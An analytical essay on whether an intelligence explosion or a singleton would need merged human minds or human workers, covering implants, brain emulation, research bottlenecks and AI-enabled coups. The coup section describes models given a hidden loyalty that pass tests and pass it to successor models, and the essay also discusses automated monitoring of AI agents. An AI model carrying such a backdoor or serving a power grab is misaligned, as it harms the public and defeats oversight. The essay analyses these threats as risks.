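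Training on a leader's outputs, often called *distillation*, probably helps followers most. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. According to Epoch AI, distillation might let a company get close to the leaders with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. The copy loses quality when it is much smaller than the original. DeepSeek-R1 answered 71.5 per cent of a set of difficult science questions correctly. A distilled model that used nearly as many parameters at a time got 62.1 per cent, and one about a twentieth of that size got 33.8 per cent.

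An intelligence explosion could weaken all these methods. The leader might stop selling its best model, so others could no longer distill it, and run AI researchers on the chips that had served customers. Its ten followers, each with a tenth as many chips, could match its total only if they worked together, and their AI researchers would be less capable. Epoch AI thinks AI's help with research could widen the gap between companies within a few years, even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

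Such a lead might also be invisible. Public indexes mostly measure models that companies have released, so if a leader kept its newest systems for its own research, its public score would stop rising, and other companies might even appear to overtake it.

A company that kept its best AI secret, however, would lose the income from selling it and might need a government to pay for its chips. If a follower stole the model anyway, it would have the same AI researchers as the leader, though fewer of them, and would trail the leader only by the time since the theft.

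The leading AI projects are close together today, which makes it more likely that several would enter an intelligence explosion at about the same time. They would probably stay close if progress were only a few times faster than now and the leaders kept selling their best models. If one project had far more chips than the rest and kept its best AI to itself, a lead of a few months could be enough for it to pull far ahead.

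### Whether the remaining powers would later merge

Even if several powers survived the explosion, they might not stay separate. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers how a multipolar world could later become a singleton. Another breakthrough might give one power the decisive strategic advantage that no one gained the first time. The powers might also unite by treaty, or one of them might outgrow the others because AI had removed some of the disadvantages of size.

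Large organisations spend much of their effort supervising their members, because employees avoid work, officials take bribes and generals plot coups. An organisation made up of copies of one AI, or of one emulated human mind, could avoid much of this supervision if the copies all had the same goals and did not put their own interests first. Bostrom calls such a group a *superorganism*. It might grow much larger than any company or government before becoming hard to manage.

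Suppose two powers start out equal, and one saves so much on supervision that it grows by 25 per cent a year while the other grows by 20 per cent. The faster one would have 99 per cent of their combined output after about 113 years, but the slower one would have plenty of time to organise itself in the same way. The faster one would keep its advantage only if the slower one couldn't or wouldn't do this, for example because its citizens refused to hand over their government and army to copies of an AI.

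A treaty could unite the powers sooner, because war would destroy things that all of them wanted. Suppose the stronger of two powers had a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, the war would destroy a fifth of what they were fighting over, and the winner would take everything left. On average, the stronger side would get 56 per cent of the original total and the weaker side 24 per cent. Any peaceful division that gave the stronger side between 56 and 76 per cent would be better for both.

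The two sides would still need a reason to trust each other. If the division made the stronger side stronger, it could break the treaty later and take the rest. Superintelligent advisers might help by designing better inspections, or the two sides could build an AI to enforce the treaty and examine that AI together before giving it any power. Each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the AI or hidden a second one elsewhere. If the enforcer could defeat either side and prevent new rivals from forming, the treaty would have created a singleton.

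## Whether either scenario needs human minds joined to machines

*Merging* here covers implanting electrodes in the brain, which surgeons already do, as well as improving the brain genetically and copying a whole mind into a computer (*uploading*), both of which might one day be possible. Whether the singularity requires merging depends on whose definition is used, though many people imagine it as the moment when humans and machines merge. A singleton doesn't require merging, because an agency could have the power to rule the world with or without altered brains.

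### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

Good's intelligence explosion does not require human minds joined to machines. In his account, people with ordinary brains build the first ultraintelligent machine, though a researcher with a brain implant might help, and machines design the later ones. He called the first machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

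Any of the four routes that Vinge listed would be enough for his singularity, and only two of them involve merging: links with computers so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent, and biological improvement of the brain. But in 1993 Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably much easier than creating pure AI, because people already have working minds to build on. So far, he looks wrong about implants. They restore abilities that patients have lost, while AI systems already write most of the code at some of the companies that develop them.

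In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil describes the singularity as the culmination of a merger between human thought and technology. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expects tiny robots in the brain to connect people's thinking to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. He expects this connection to have multiplied human intelligence millions of times by 2045.

Kurzweil's singularity requires human minds to merge with machines only because he defines it that way. If machines in a data centre redesigned themselves into superintelligence while everyone's brain stayed the same, that would be Good's intelligence explosion but not Kurzweil's singularity. Kurzweil's forecast that people will merge with AI is a separate claim, and its schedule is tight, because no one has shown a robot of the kind he predicts working in a human brain, and the implants that could come closest are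 still experimental.

### Why Bostrom doubts that implants lead to superintelligence

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers implants that would give people perfect recall, fast arithmetic and a direct connection to computers. He thinks they are unlikely to produce superintelligence, partly because of the medical risks. Surgery can cause infection or bleeding, and electrodes can move. In one study, Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than other patients on tests of verbal fluency, attention and memory. Someone with a severe disability might accept such risks, but a healthy person would want a very large benefit in return.

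Bostrom doubts that brain implants would bring a large benefit, because people can already get most of it from an external computer. The eye sends the brain nearly 10 million bits of information per second, and the visual cortex is highly adapted to interpreting them. More data would not make anyone think much faster unless engineers also upgraded the parts of the brain that interpret it. Those parts make up almost the whole brain, so the implant would have to be an artificial brain, which is AGI. Once engineers had built that, they would have no reason to implant it.

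People also could not simply download knowledge from one another. *SRG 4*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, explains that each brain represents concepts in its own way. One person's brain could not use a file of another person's knowledge of chemistry.

The argument about the eye concerns information going into the brain, but people send information out much more slowly. An implant that read their intentions directly could speed this up, but it would save only the time they spend typing or speaking. If a programmer thinks for seven hours a day and types for one, instant typing would raise her output by about 14 per cent.

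A hybrid could be better than either a brain or a computer alone as long as each could do things the other could not. That is a reason to expect useful implants before AGI, but only a weak reason to expect them to remain important afterwards, because the brain would contribute less as the machine improved.

### What implants can do in 2026

Several groups have published measurements of implants that turn brain activity into text, speech or cursor movements:

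| Implant | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neuralink, moving a cursor | Several of 21 participants | 8 to 10 bits per second, with one participant above 10 |
| Neuralink, typing | Some of the same group | Up to 40 words a minute |
| BrainGate, typing | The faster of two participants | 22 words a minute, with 1.6 per cent of words wrong |
| University of California, Davis, speech | One participant | 56 words a minute, with 99 per cent accuracy in controlled tests |

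The Neuralink figures come from the company itself. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports that able-bodied people using a mouse also average 8 to 10 bits per second. In 1993, Vinge thought that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients, and paralysed people now find 10 bits per second useful. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that Neuralink is aiming for a conversational speed of 140 words a minute.

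The BrainGate participants tried to move their paralysed fingers as if typing, and software worked out the letters. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) says that they could calibrate the system with as few as 30 sentences and that a language model then corrected the text. The faster participant typed 110 characters a minute, compared with 90 for an earlier BrainGate implant that decoded handwriting, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

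Casey Harrell, who uses the speech implant, has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses people. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that Harrell produced two million words with the implant over two years of daily use without researchers present.

These are remarkable treatments, but they support Bostrom's point that enhancement is much harder than therapy. The best cursor control roughly matches an ordinary mouse, and the fastest speech is 40 per cent of the speed Neuralink is targeting for conversation, so a healthy person would gain little or nothing from any of these devices. They also only read signals from the brain, whereas perfect recall or fast arithmetic would require sending information back in a form the brain could use.

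Bostrom's argument about medical risk has become somewhat weaker. Neuralink says its device has caused no serious harm, and that signal quality improved in 18 of the 20 people who received implants after the first patient, whose implant threads had partly pulled out. But 21 people are too few to show that the device is safe. If it seriously harmed one user in ten, there would still be an 11 per cent chance that none of the 21 would be seriously harmed. As of 30 October 2026, no health regulator had approved the device.

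Neuralink has also connected an implant to Grok, an AI agent that can carry out tasks on a computer. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) describes a prototype that one participant has tried, with no published data on its speed or accuracy. The implant lets him give instructions to the agent, which runs outside his head. Someone who can speak could give it the same instructions aloud.

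### Improving the brain biologically

Genetic enhancement could have larger effects than implants. Bostrom thinks genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member was more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived, whereas better nutrition produces only modest gains. One method is *iterated embryo selection*. A laboratory would choose the most promising embryos, turn their cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and repeat the process, fitting many rounds of selection into one human generation. Another method is to remove the slightly harmful mutations that everyone carries.

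A commenter on *SRG 4* rewrites Good's argument with an "ultraintelligent person" who can produce even better people. This loop would need altered humans and no AI, but it would be extremely slow. If each round took 25 years, because the children had to grow up before they could do research, only four rounds would fit into a century, compared with 400 training runs of three months each. Another commenter points out that even someone far more intelligent than von Neumann could not master every field, because a person has limited time and memory.

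In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom argues that enhancement would bring forward the day when machines overtake people, rather than help people keep up, since more intelligent researchers would make faster progress in computer science. He still thinks it would be good on balance for more competent people to oversee the transition. But those people would have to be ready in time, and a child born in 2027 will turn 18 only in 2045, the year Kurzweil predicts for the singularity.

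### Copying a mind into a computer

*Whole-brain emulation* would copy a particular person's brain closely enough for the copy to think as that person does. Bostrom describes the process in these steps:

1. Technicians freeze a brain or turn it into a glass-like solid, then cut it into thin slices.
2. Microscopes photograph the slices, and software uses the images to map the connections between neurons.
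3. Scientists combine this map with models of how each type of neuron behaves.
4. A powerful computer runs the result.

Bostrom thinks emulating a human brain would take very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. An emulation would also need to capture how strongly each neuron responds and how the connections change as the brain learns, which a wiring map doesn't show.

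Early emulations might be crude and produce a distorted mind. Bostrom expects that even before then, brain research will give AI developers ideas they could use without copying anyone's mind. Work on emulation could therefore speed up an intelligence explosion without ever producing a working upload.

If emulation worked, an enhanced upload might become the highest agency in a singleton. One of Bostrom's examples is a "transcending upload". At 1,000 times human speed, an upload could do a year's thinking in under nine hours and make copies of itself to work on its plans. To rule the world, it would still need a lead over rival uploads and AIs, and a way to overcome armed states.

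In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes a world where brain emulation leads to many competing minds. He assumes that emulation arrives before ordinary AI reaches human level. Companies copy the most productive people, so most emulated minds, or "ems", descend from perhaps a few hundred humans. Because anyone can copy a good worker cheaply, wages fall close to the cost of running an em. The economy might double about every month, and ordinary people would have to live on their investments.

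Hanson's world has explosive growth and uploaded minds but no singleton, which shows that uploading alone does not unite a civilisation. A group of copied minds with shared goals could later outgrow the rest, as in Bostrom's idea of a superorganism. But Hanson's scenario, in which uploads arrive before human-level AI, looks less likely than it did in 2016, because AI systems now do part of AI research and no one has emulated a human brain.

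Uploading also raises a question about what counts as merging. People disagree about whether the copy would be the same person as the original. If it would not, and the scan destroys the brain, the human has died and a machine has taken their place. The answer doesn't affect an upload's power, but it would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to become one.

### Chalmers's four options

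Chalmers asks what place people would have in a world that contained AI far above the human level. He sees four options:

- **Extinction.** Humans die out.
- **Isolation.** Humans and the AI systems live apart, perhaps with one group in a virtual world, and have little or no contact.
- **Inferiority.** They share a world, but humans are much less capable.
- **Integration.** Humans become superintelligent themselves, through enhancement or uploading.

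Chalmers prefers integration. He compares isolation to a culture that shuts out progress elsewhere. He fears that living as the machines' inferiors would make human lives much less significant, and it might also be unworkable because the machines would think much faster than people. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from his 2010 paper, he adds that matching the machines in the long run would probably mean giving up the biological brain entirely. People might replace it part by part or scan it into a computer.

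The options describe what could happen to people after superintelligence exists, and only integration involves merging. Chalmers argues for integration on the grounds that it would be good for people, which does not make merging a condition for an intelligence explosion. His case against inferiority is also open to doubt, since people still play chess and care about winning decades after computers surpassed the best human players. Living with superior machines would be much worse if they also controlled whether people had food and freedom, which depends on who holds power.

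Merging human minds with machines would create a problem for a singleton, because if anyone could become superintelligent, some people might grow strong enough to challenge the ruling agency. The agency would have to always stay ahead of them or limit how far people could enhance themselves, so a singleton could be a reason people do not merge with machines.

### Zweibelson's contrast

In *The Singleton Paradox*, an article in a Marine Corps University journal, Zweibelson (2023) says that people often confuse a singleton with a singularity. He associates the singularity with *transhumanism*, the idea that people could use technology to move beyond their biological limits. Genetic modification, implants and nanotechnology might turn them into a new kind of being. His singleton, by contrast, is a superintelligence, most likely an AI, that takes over decisions for a whole society.

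Zweibelson's article allows for a singularity without merging, although the contrast makes merging look essential. He also describes a singularity as the point when machines can teach and improve themselves, and says machines alone might drive the acceleration. That is close to Good's loop, so only some versions of the singularity are linked to transhumanism.

Zweibelson's account of the singleton is narrower than Bostrom's. He acknowledges that Bostrom lets a political or ideological group qualify, but argues that ordinary human intelligence has so far proved insufficient. He even rules out the Borg, the networked cyborgs of *Star Trek*, because clever humans can outwit them. Bostrom does not require superintelligence, so a democratic world republic run entirely by unaltered people could qualify.

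Low intelligence is also not a good explanation for the lack of a singleton so far. Rome and the British Empire had rivals who could resist them, and if everyone had been twice as clever, those rivals would have been cleverer too. Greater intelligence helps an agency rule the world only if its opponents lack it, or if it enables all sides to agree.

Zweibelson also says that people might live well under a singleton but would no longer have free will. In his view, a singleton does not exist if humans "exercise different judgments" or can change direction against the authority's wishes. Bostrom would agree that no one inside a singleton can successfully defy its highest agency. But that agency could be an elected parliament, so a singleton can leave plenty of room for human judgement.

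Zweibelson is right that enhancement alone would not create a singleton. He says that a network of "super-enhanced" people who remained independent could form sophisticated societies without becoming a singleton, and that a single superintelligent person would not automatically rule. This fits Bostrom's definition, because other powers could remain in both cases.

He gives a military reason why states might merge soldiers with machines anyway. An ordinary soldier might control three or four combat systems, while one with implants might control 300 or 400. These numbers are hypothetical and hard to believe given present implants. At 10 bits per second, a soldier could send each of 400 drones one bit every 40 seconds. The drones would have to make nearly all their own decisions, and a soldier without an implant could command them almost as well.

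### Whether the merger must continue

The answer also depends on whether merging only has to start a scenario or has to continue after it:

| Scenario | To bring it about | Once it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Good's intelligence explosion | Irrelevant to the loop | Not needed |
| Vinge's singularity | Optional, since two of the four routes do without it | Not needed |
| Kurzweil's singularity | Required by definition | People must survive as part of the merged minds, but their biological brains need not |
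| Singleton | Optional, since a world republic or an AI could rule | Not needed, and the ruler might restrict it |
| Hanson's world of ems | Required, since the ems are copies of people | The original people are no longer needed |

A singleton ruled by a transcending upload would also require copying a human mind, but it could continue after the original person died. The ruler would then have come from a human mind without being joined to a living human.

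Competition would give people who had merged with machines a reason to replace what was left of their biological brains, because the brain would limit how fast the whole mind could think. If a merged mind used its brain for one-hundredth of its thinking, it could never think more than 100 times as fast as a person, however much engineers sped up the rest. A rival with no biological part would not have that limit.

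Even uploads might not stay recognisably human. Vinge argued that a mind would have to keep growing to live for ever, because one with a fixed capacity would resemble a repeating loop of tape after a few thousand years. He wondered how much fellow-feeling the later mind would have for the person it had once been. If he is right, a merger could continue indefinitely while its human part became an ever smaller share of the whole.

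A singleton could remove the competitive pressure because it has no rivals to match. It could let people keep their biological brains and think at whatever speed they liked, without the risk that someone faster would conquer them. It could also force implants on its subjects to watch or influence their thoughts. The typing implants of 2026 would be poor tools for this because they depend on users deliberately trying to move their fingers. But Neuralink's newest prototype can already detect from brain activity when its user wants to speak, which users previously had to signal by pressing a button.

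## Whether either scenario needs human workers and followers

Both scenarios could still depend on people with unaltered brains. An intelligence explosion might need them as researchers, and a singleton might need them as soldiers, officials and taxpayers. This dependence gives people some power, because anyone whose work is irreplaceable can slow or stop the process by refusing to take part.

### The bottleneck formula

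Suppose a research project takes 100 days and people must do a tenth of the work themselves. If AI does the rest 100 times as fast, its 90 days shrink to 0.9, but people still take 10. The project now takes 10.9 days, so it is only about nine times as fast as before. In general:

**speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)**

Here *h* is the share of the work that people must still do, and *s* is the speed-up of the rest. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law.

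| Share people must do (*h*) | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 0% | 10 times | 100 times | no limit |

Once AI is fast, reducing the human share, *h*, helps far more than making the AI even faster. The speed-up cannot exceed 1 ÷ *h*, which is why Binder's limit was 20-fold growth when people had to do one task in 20. Having people start the next project while AI works on the current one would not raise this limit. In the example, it would increase the speed-up only from 9.2 to 10.

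A tenfold acceleration therefore requires a human share of less than 10 per cent. A thousandfold acceleration requires less than 0.1 per cent, or two hours of a 2,000-hour working year. People could stay involved in a modest intelligence explosion but not in an extreme one.

The formula treats *h* as fixed, but *h* changes as AI takes over more tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that once Claude, the company's AI, was writing most of its code, human review became the bottleneck. Claude now checks proposed changes too. Anthropic estimates that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

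### How much of AI research people still do

Anthropic reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research in August 2026, under human supervision. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, this is level AL4 on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). More than 90 per cent of the work is at AL4 or at AL3, the level where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic found no work at AL5.

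These percentages show who leads the work, not how many hours people spend on it, so they are not values of *h*. AI helps with nearly all of the other 74 per cent. If people did that share without any help, research could become at most 1.35 times as fast. The ratings are also uncertain. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI.

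Supervising AI agents can take people very little time. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. Mint reports that software checked every action in advance, and that a second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People received about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. These figures don't show that 50 transcripts are enough to catch a serious problem.

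OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in the company's research division were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was a minimal fraction of the agents' output, and people still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

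Human intervention does not always take long. If a researcher spends ten minutes correcting an agent on a task that used to take six hours, *h* is under 3 per cent and the maximum speedup is 36-fold. If the agent has to wait until the next morning for the correction, most of that gain disappears.

Measures of output can also hide the human bottleneck. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. A commenter on a LessWrong post by Kwa argues that if engineers had spent half their time on other work, and that work was a strict bottleneck, faster coding could at most double their output of useful code. So either the other work was not a strict bottleneck, or much of the new code was worth less than the old. Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that some of the code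 was for tools and repairs that no one would otherwise have bothered with.

Some parts of research would be hard to speed up even without people. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, named after one of Anthropic's models, includes a guess that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. In the formula, that is equivalent to 37.5 per cent of the process not speeding up at all. Much of that share could be time spent waiting for computers to finish experiments, and that wait would remain even if AI replaced every researcher.

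METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, the company's progress had probably doubled in pace, mostly because AI was helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without those researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, says that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders still can't calculate *h*.

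### Whether AI can choose what to work on

The work that remains with people is mostly judgement, such as deciding which questions matter and when to abandon an approach. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving AI agents the central questions of two papers submitted to a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and access to chips for experiments. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

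They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, although most of the study's collaborators had predicted that they would get stuck in a loop of errors. Their first hypotheses were also much like the original researchers'. But the agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and weak tests, and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

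The agents also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. These reviewers found many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but mixed the serious ones with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of starting again.

Agents do much better when people define the problem and how to score the answer. Anthropic gave a group of them an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was how much they closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, although their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

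Two rejected papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and his colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result, but both companies have since released stronger models. Kirgis and his colleagues also point out that no one knows how much progress in AI depends on open-ended research. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from making systems bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, with major new ideas arriving years apart. If that is right, research could become many times as fast even if people kept all the decisions about its direction. If those decisions took up 5 per cent of the original work, for example, research could become at most 20 times as fast.

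### What happened to human-machine teams in chess

Chess has a longer history of people and machines working together. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. The computers cancelled out much of his advantage in calculation.

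In 2005, an online chess tournament allowed teams with any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs with three computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Garry Kasparov concluded in a 2010 essay that a good method of working with the computer could matter more than the strength of either the player or the computer.

Chess programs have since become much stronger, and the human contribution has probably shrunk to almost nothing. A person improves the team only if overruling the program gains more than it loses, and even the world champion would now seldom be right to overrule it. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs, nearly all top-level games end in draws. This fits with people no longer adding much, but it could also mean that the programs play so well that there is little room for improvement.

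People may remain useful in research for longer than they did in chess, because chess has fixed rules and a clear winner. Anthropic compared Claude's judgement with its researchers' at 129 points where a researcher had made a poor choice. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, judged that Anthropic's best model in April 2026 suggested a better next step 64 per cent of the time. At 127 points where the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20 per cent of the time.

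If the two kinds of moment were equally common, the researcher's choice would be better 58 per cent of the time and the model's 42 per cent. On this evidence, a research team that could tell which of them to trust would still do better than either alone. But the best model five months earlier had scored 51 per cent on the first set, and nothing suggests that the human advantage on the second set is permanent.

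### Why rulers have needed followers

No ruler can collect a country's taxes or put down a revolt alone. David Hume argued in 1741 that all governments rest on opinion, because the governed are always stronger than their governors. Even a tyrant who rules by fear needs guards who choose to obey.

In March 1920, for example, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. The elected government fled. Kapp had enough soldiers to hold the capital, but he couldn't run it because workers went on a general strike and senior officials refused to carry out his orders. He gave up after four days.

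Rulers have also needed their subjects' money. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for 11 years, but in 1640 he had to recall it because he could not otherwise pay for a war against the Scots. Governments that get most of their revenue from oil have less need to bargain with taxpayers, and some political scientists think this is why so many of them are autocratic. Others dispute this, and Norway stayed a democracy after finding oil, though it had already been one for decades.

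The need for followers also makes plots hard to keep secret. Suppose everyone who joins a plot has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A plot with 20 members has an 82 per cent chance of staying secret, but one with 500 members has less than a 1 per cent chance. Anything that reduces the number of people a plot needs makes it much more likely to stay secret until the plotters act.

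### Coups with few people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove a check on seizing power, which is the need to persuade many people to help. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group, or even one person, could seize power without that help.

In one version, a head of government uses AI systems loyal only to that leader to replace people who might refuse an illegal order. In another, someone inside an AI company gives its models a hidden loyalty. The models behave normally in tests, the army and civil service adopt them, and later models inherit the loyalty because the earlier ones help build them. A small group might also keep the most capable AI for itself, leaving everyone else with older models, and use it to plan a coup, find weaknesses in military computers or design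 weapons.

Anthropic suggests that an organisation of 100 people might one day do the work of 100,000, and warns that governments could use such power to surveil whole populations. At that rate, East Germany's secret police could have managed with 91 staff instead of 91,000. A ruler can watch and reward 91 people much more easily than 91,000, and each of the 91 knows that few others could join a mutiny.

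Chan and colleagues likewise expect that automating key functions of the state could reduce the human support needed to seize power. They add that people with secret access to the best AI might use it to persuade important decision-makers. Plotters who could persuade generals this way would not need to replace them with machines.

The argument has several weak points. The first is that software can plan an operation or read intercepted messages, but today's armies still need people to load, fuel and repair their weapons. A coup that relied on robots would have to wait until someone had built enough of them, and legislators, courts and rival commanders might notice the buildup. This objection is weaker if a leader already controls the army and needs AI only to replace the people most likely to refuse.

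The plotters' opponents could also have AI. If several companies sold equally capable models, investigators could use them to search for hidden loyalties, and opposition parties could use them to organise. The danger is therefore greatest when one group is far ahead, and whether that happens depends on how quickly AI spreads.

AI systems might also refuse orders. Copies of one model with the same instructions would probably all make the same decision, whereas soldiers decide separately, so some may disobey even if most do not. If developers could train the model to refuse illegal orders reliably, the whole force would refuse them, which would be a stronger check than most human armies provide. If someone had trained it to obey a particular person, none of the copies would refuse. The strength of this check would therefore depend on who controlled the training and whether outsiders could inspect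 the result.

No one has yet carried out a coup with AI, so the case rests on the history of ordinary coups and on forecasts of what AI will be able to do. It seems strong as a warning about what could happen if a country automated its army without independent checks. It is weaker as an account of how a singleton might form, because someone who seized one country would still face the others. But if that country already had a large lead in AI, the new ruler would control that lead and would not need public support to use it.

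### Losing influence when no one wins

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose their influence without a coup or a single winner. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. As AI takes over these roles, these institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes.

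Each step could look sensible to the people taking it. A company that refuses to give its work to cheaper AI goes bankrupt. A government that lets AI draft its laws and allocate its budget acts faster than a neighbour that does not. In many rich countries, about half of government revenue comes from taxes on wages and other personal income, including social security contributions. If AI companies paid most of the tax instead, ministers would have more reason to worry about those companies leaving than about unemployed voters.

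The losses could also reinforce one another. Companies that no longer needed workers could spend more on lobbying for favorable laws, and AI systems that produced most news and entertainment could shape what voters wanted. People might still own property and vote, but they would understand less and less about the decisions made in their name.

People may keep their rights even when no one needs their labour. Retired people in rich countries do little paid work, yet they vote, collect pensions and have a great deal of political influence. Citizens could likewise vote to tax AI companies and share the proceeds. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and people count the votes and enforce the pension laws. Their rights would be much less certain to survive if machines did the work, counted the votes and enforced the laws, and nearly everyone was in the pensioners' position.

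AI that faithfully served its users might help them protect their interests, which would remove some of the danger but would not solve the coordination problem. Even if every government had an honest AI adviser, each might still recommend automating the army because neighbouring countries were automating theirs. An agreement to stop might be better for everyone, but no single adviser could bring it about.

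A coup would leave at least a few people in charge, whereas gradual disempowerment might eventually leave none. Gradual disempowerment requires no intelligence explosion, only AI that becomes cheaper and better than people at most of their work. The world could remain multipolar throughout, with states that still competed but had little need of their citizens. The argument is harder to test than the one about coups because the change would be slow and have no clear turning point. A fall in workers' share of income would be consistent with it, but could also have many other explanations.

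### When people become optional

An intelligence explosion needs people at the beginning to build the first systems, choose their goals and pay for the chips. Research could continue without them once AI could judge which projects were worth pursuing about as well as people do, which agents had not managed in the 2026 tests. People would still be needed outside the laboratory. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* points out that they oversee the huge computing infrastructure that AI runs on. An explosion in software that lasted a few months could rely on the chips already installed and the technicians who maintain them. One that required new mines, factories and power stations would need human workers until robots could replace them.

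Companies might keep researchers they no longer need. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI *could* do as well and as cheaply as people from research that it actually does, because regulation or slow adoption could keep people employed. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking the share of an AI company's research spending that goes to capital, such as chips. A sharp rise in that share would be one sign that the company was replacing its researchers.

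A singleton could do without followers only if machines could fight, police, collect revenue and maintain themselves. Until then, it would depend on people, however it came to power. A singleton that formed before AGI would therefore have to win or force the cooperation of a great many people, and might later lose it. One that came out of an intelligence explosion might never need that cooperation.

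A singleton that rests on consent needs people for their consent rather than their labour. In a democratic world republic, the voters are part of the agency that makes the highest decisions. If machines took over those decisions, a different agency would be in charge, even if it passed the same laws. A singleton based on a shared moral code would end if no one followed the code, although Bostrom's definition does not require the followers to be human.

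But needing consent in this sense would not force the government to keep asking for it. A world republic with an automated army could cancel its elections and remain a singleton, though no longer a democratic one. To prevent this, its founders could deliberately keep a human bottleneck by building the army's AI to act only on orders signed by elected officials from several regions. A state with powerful rivals might decide that the delay was too dangerous, but a singleton could accept it because it would have no such rivals.
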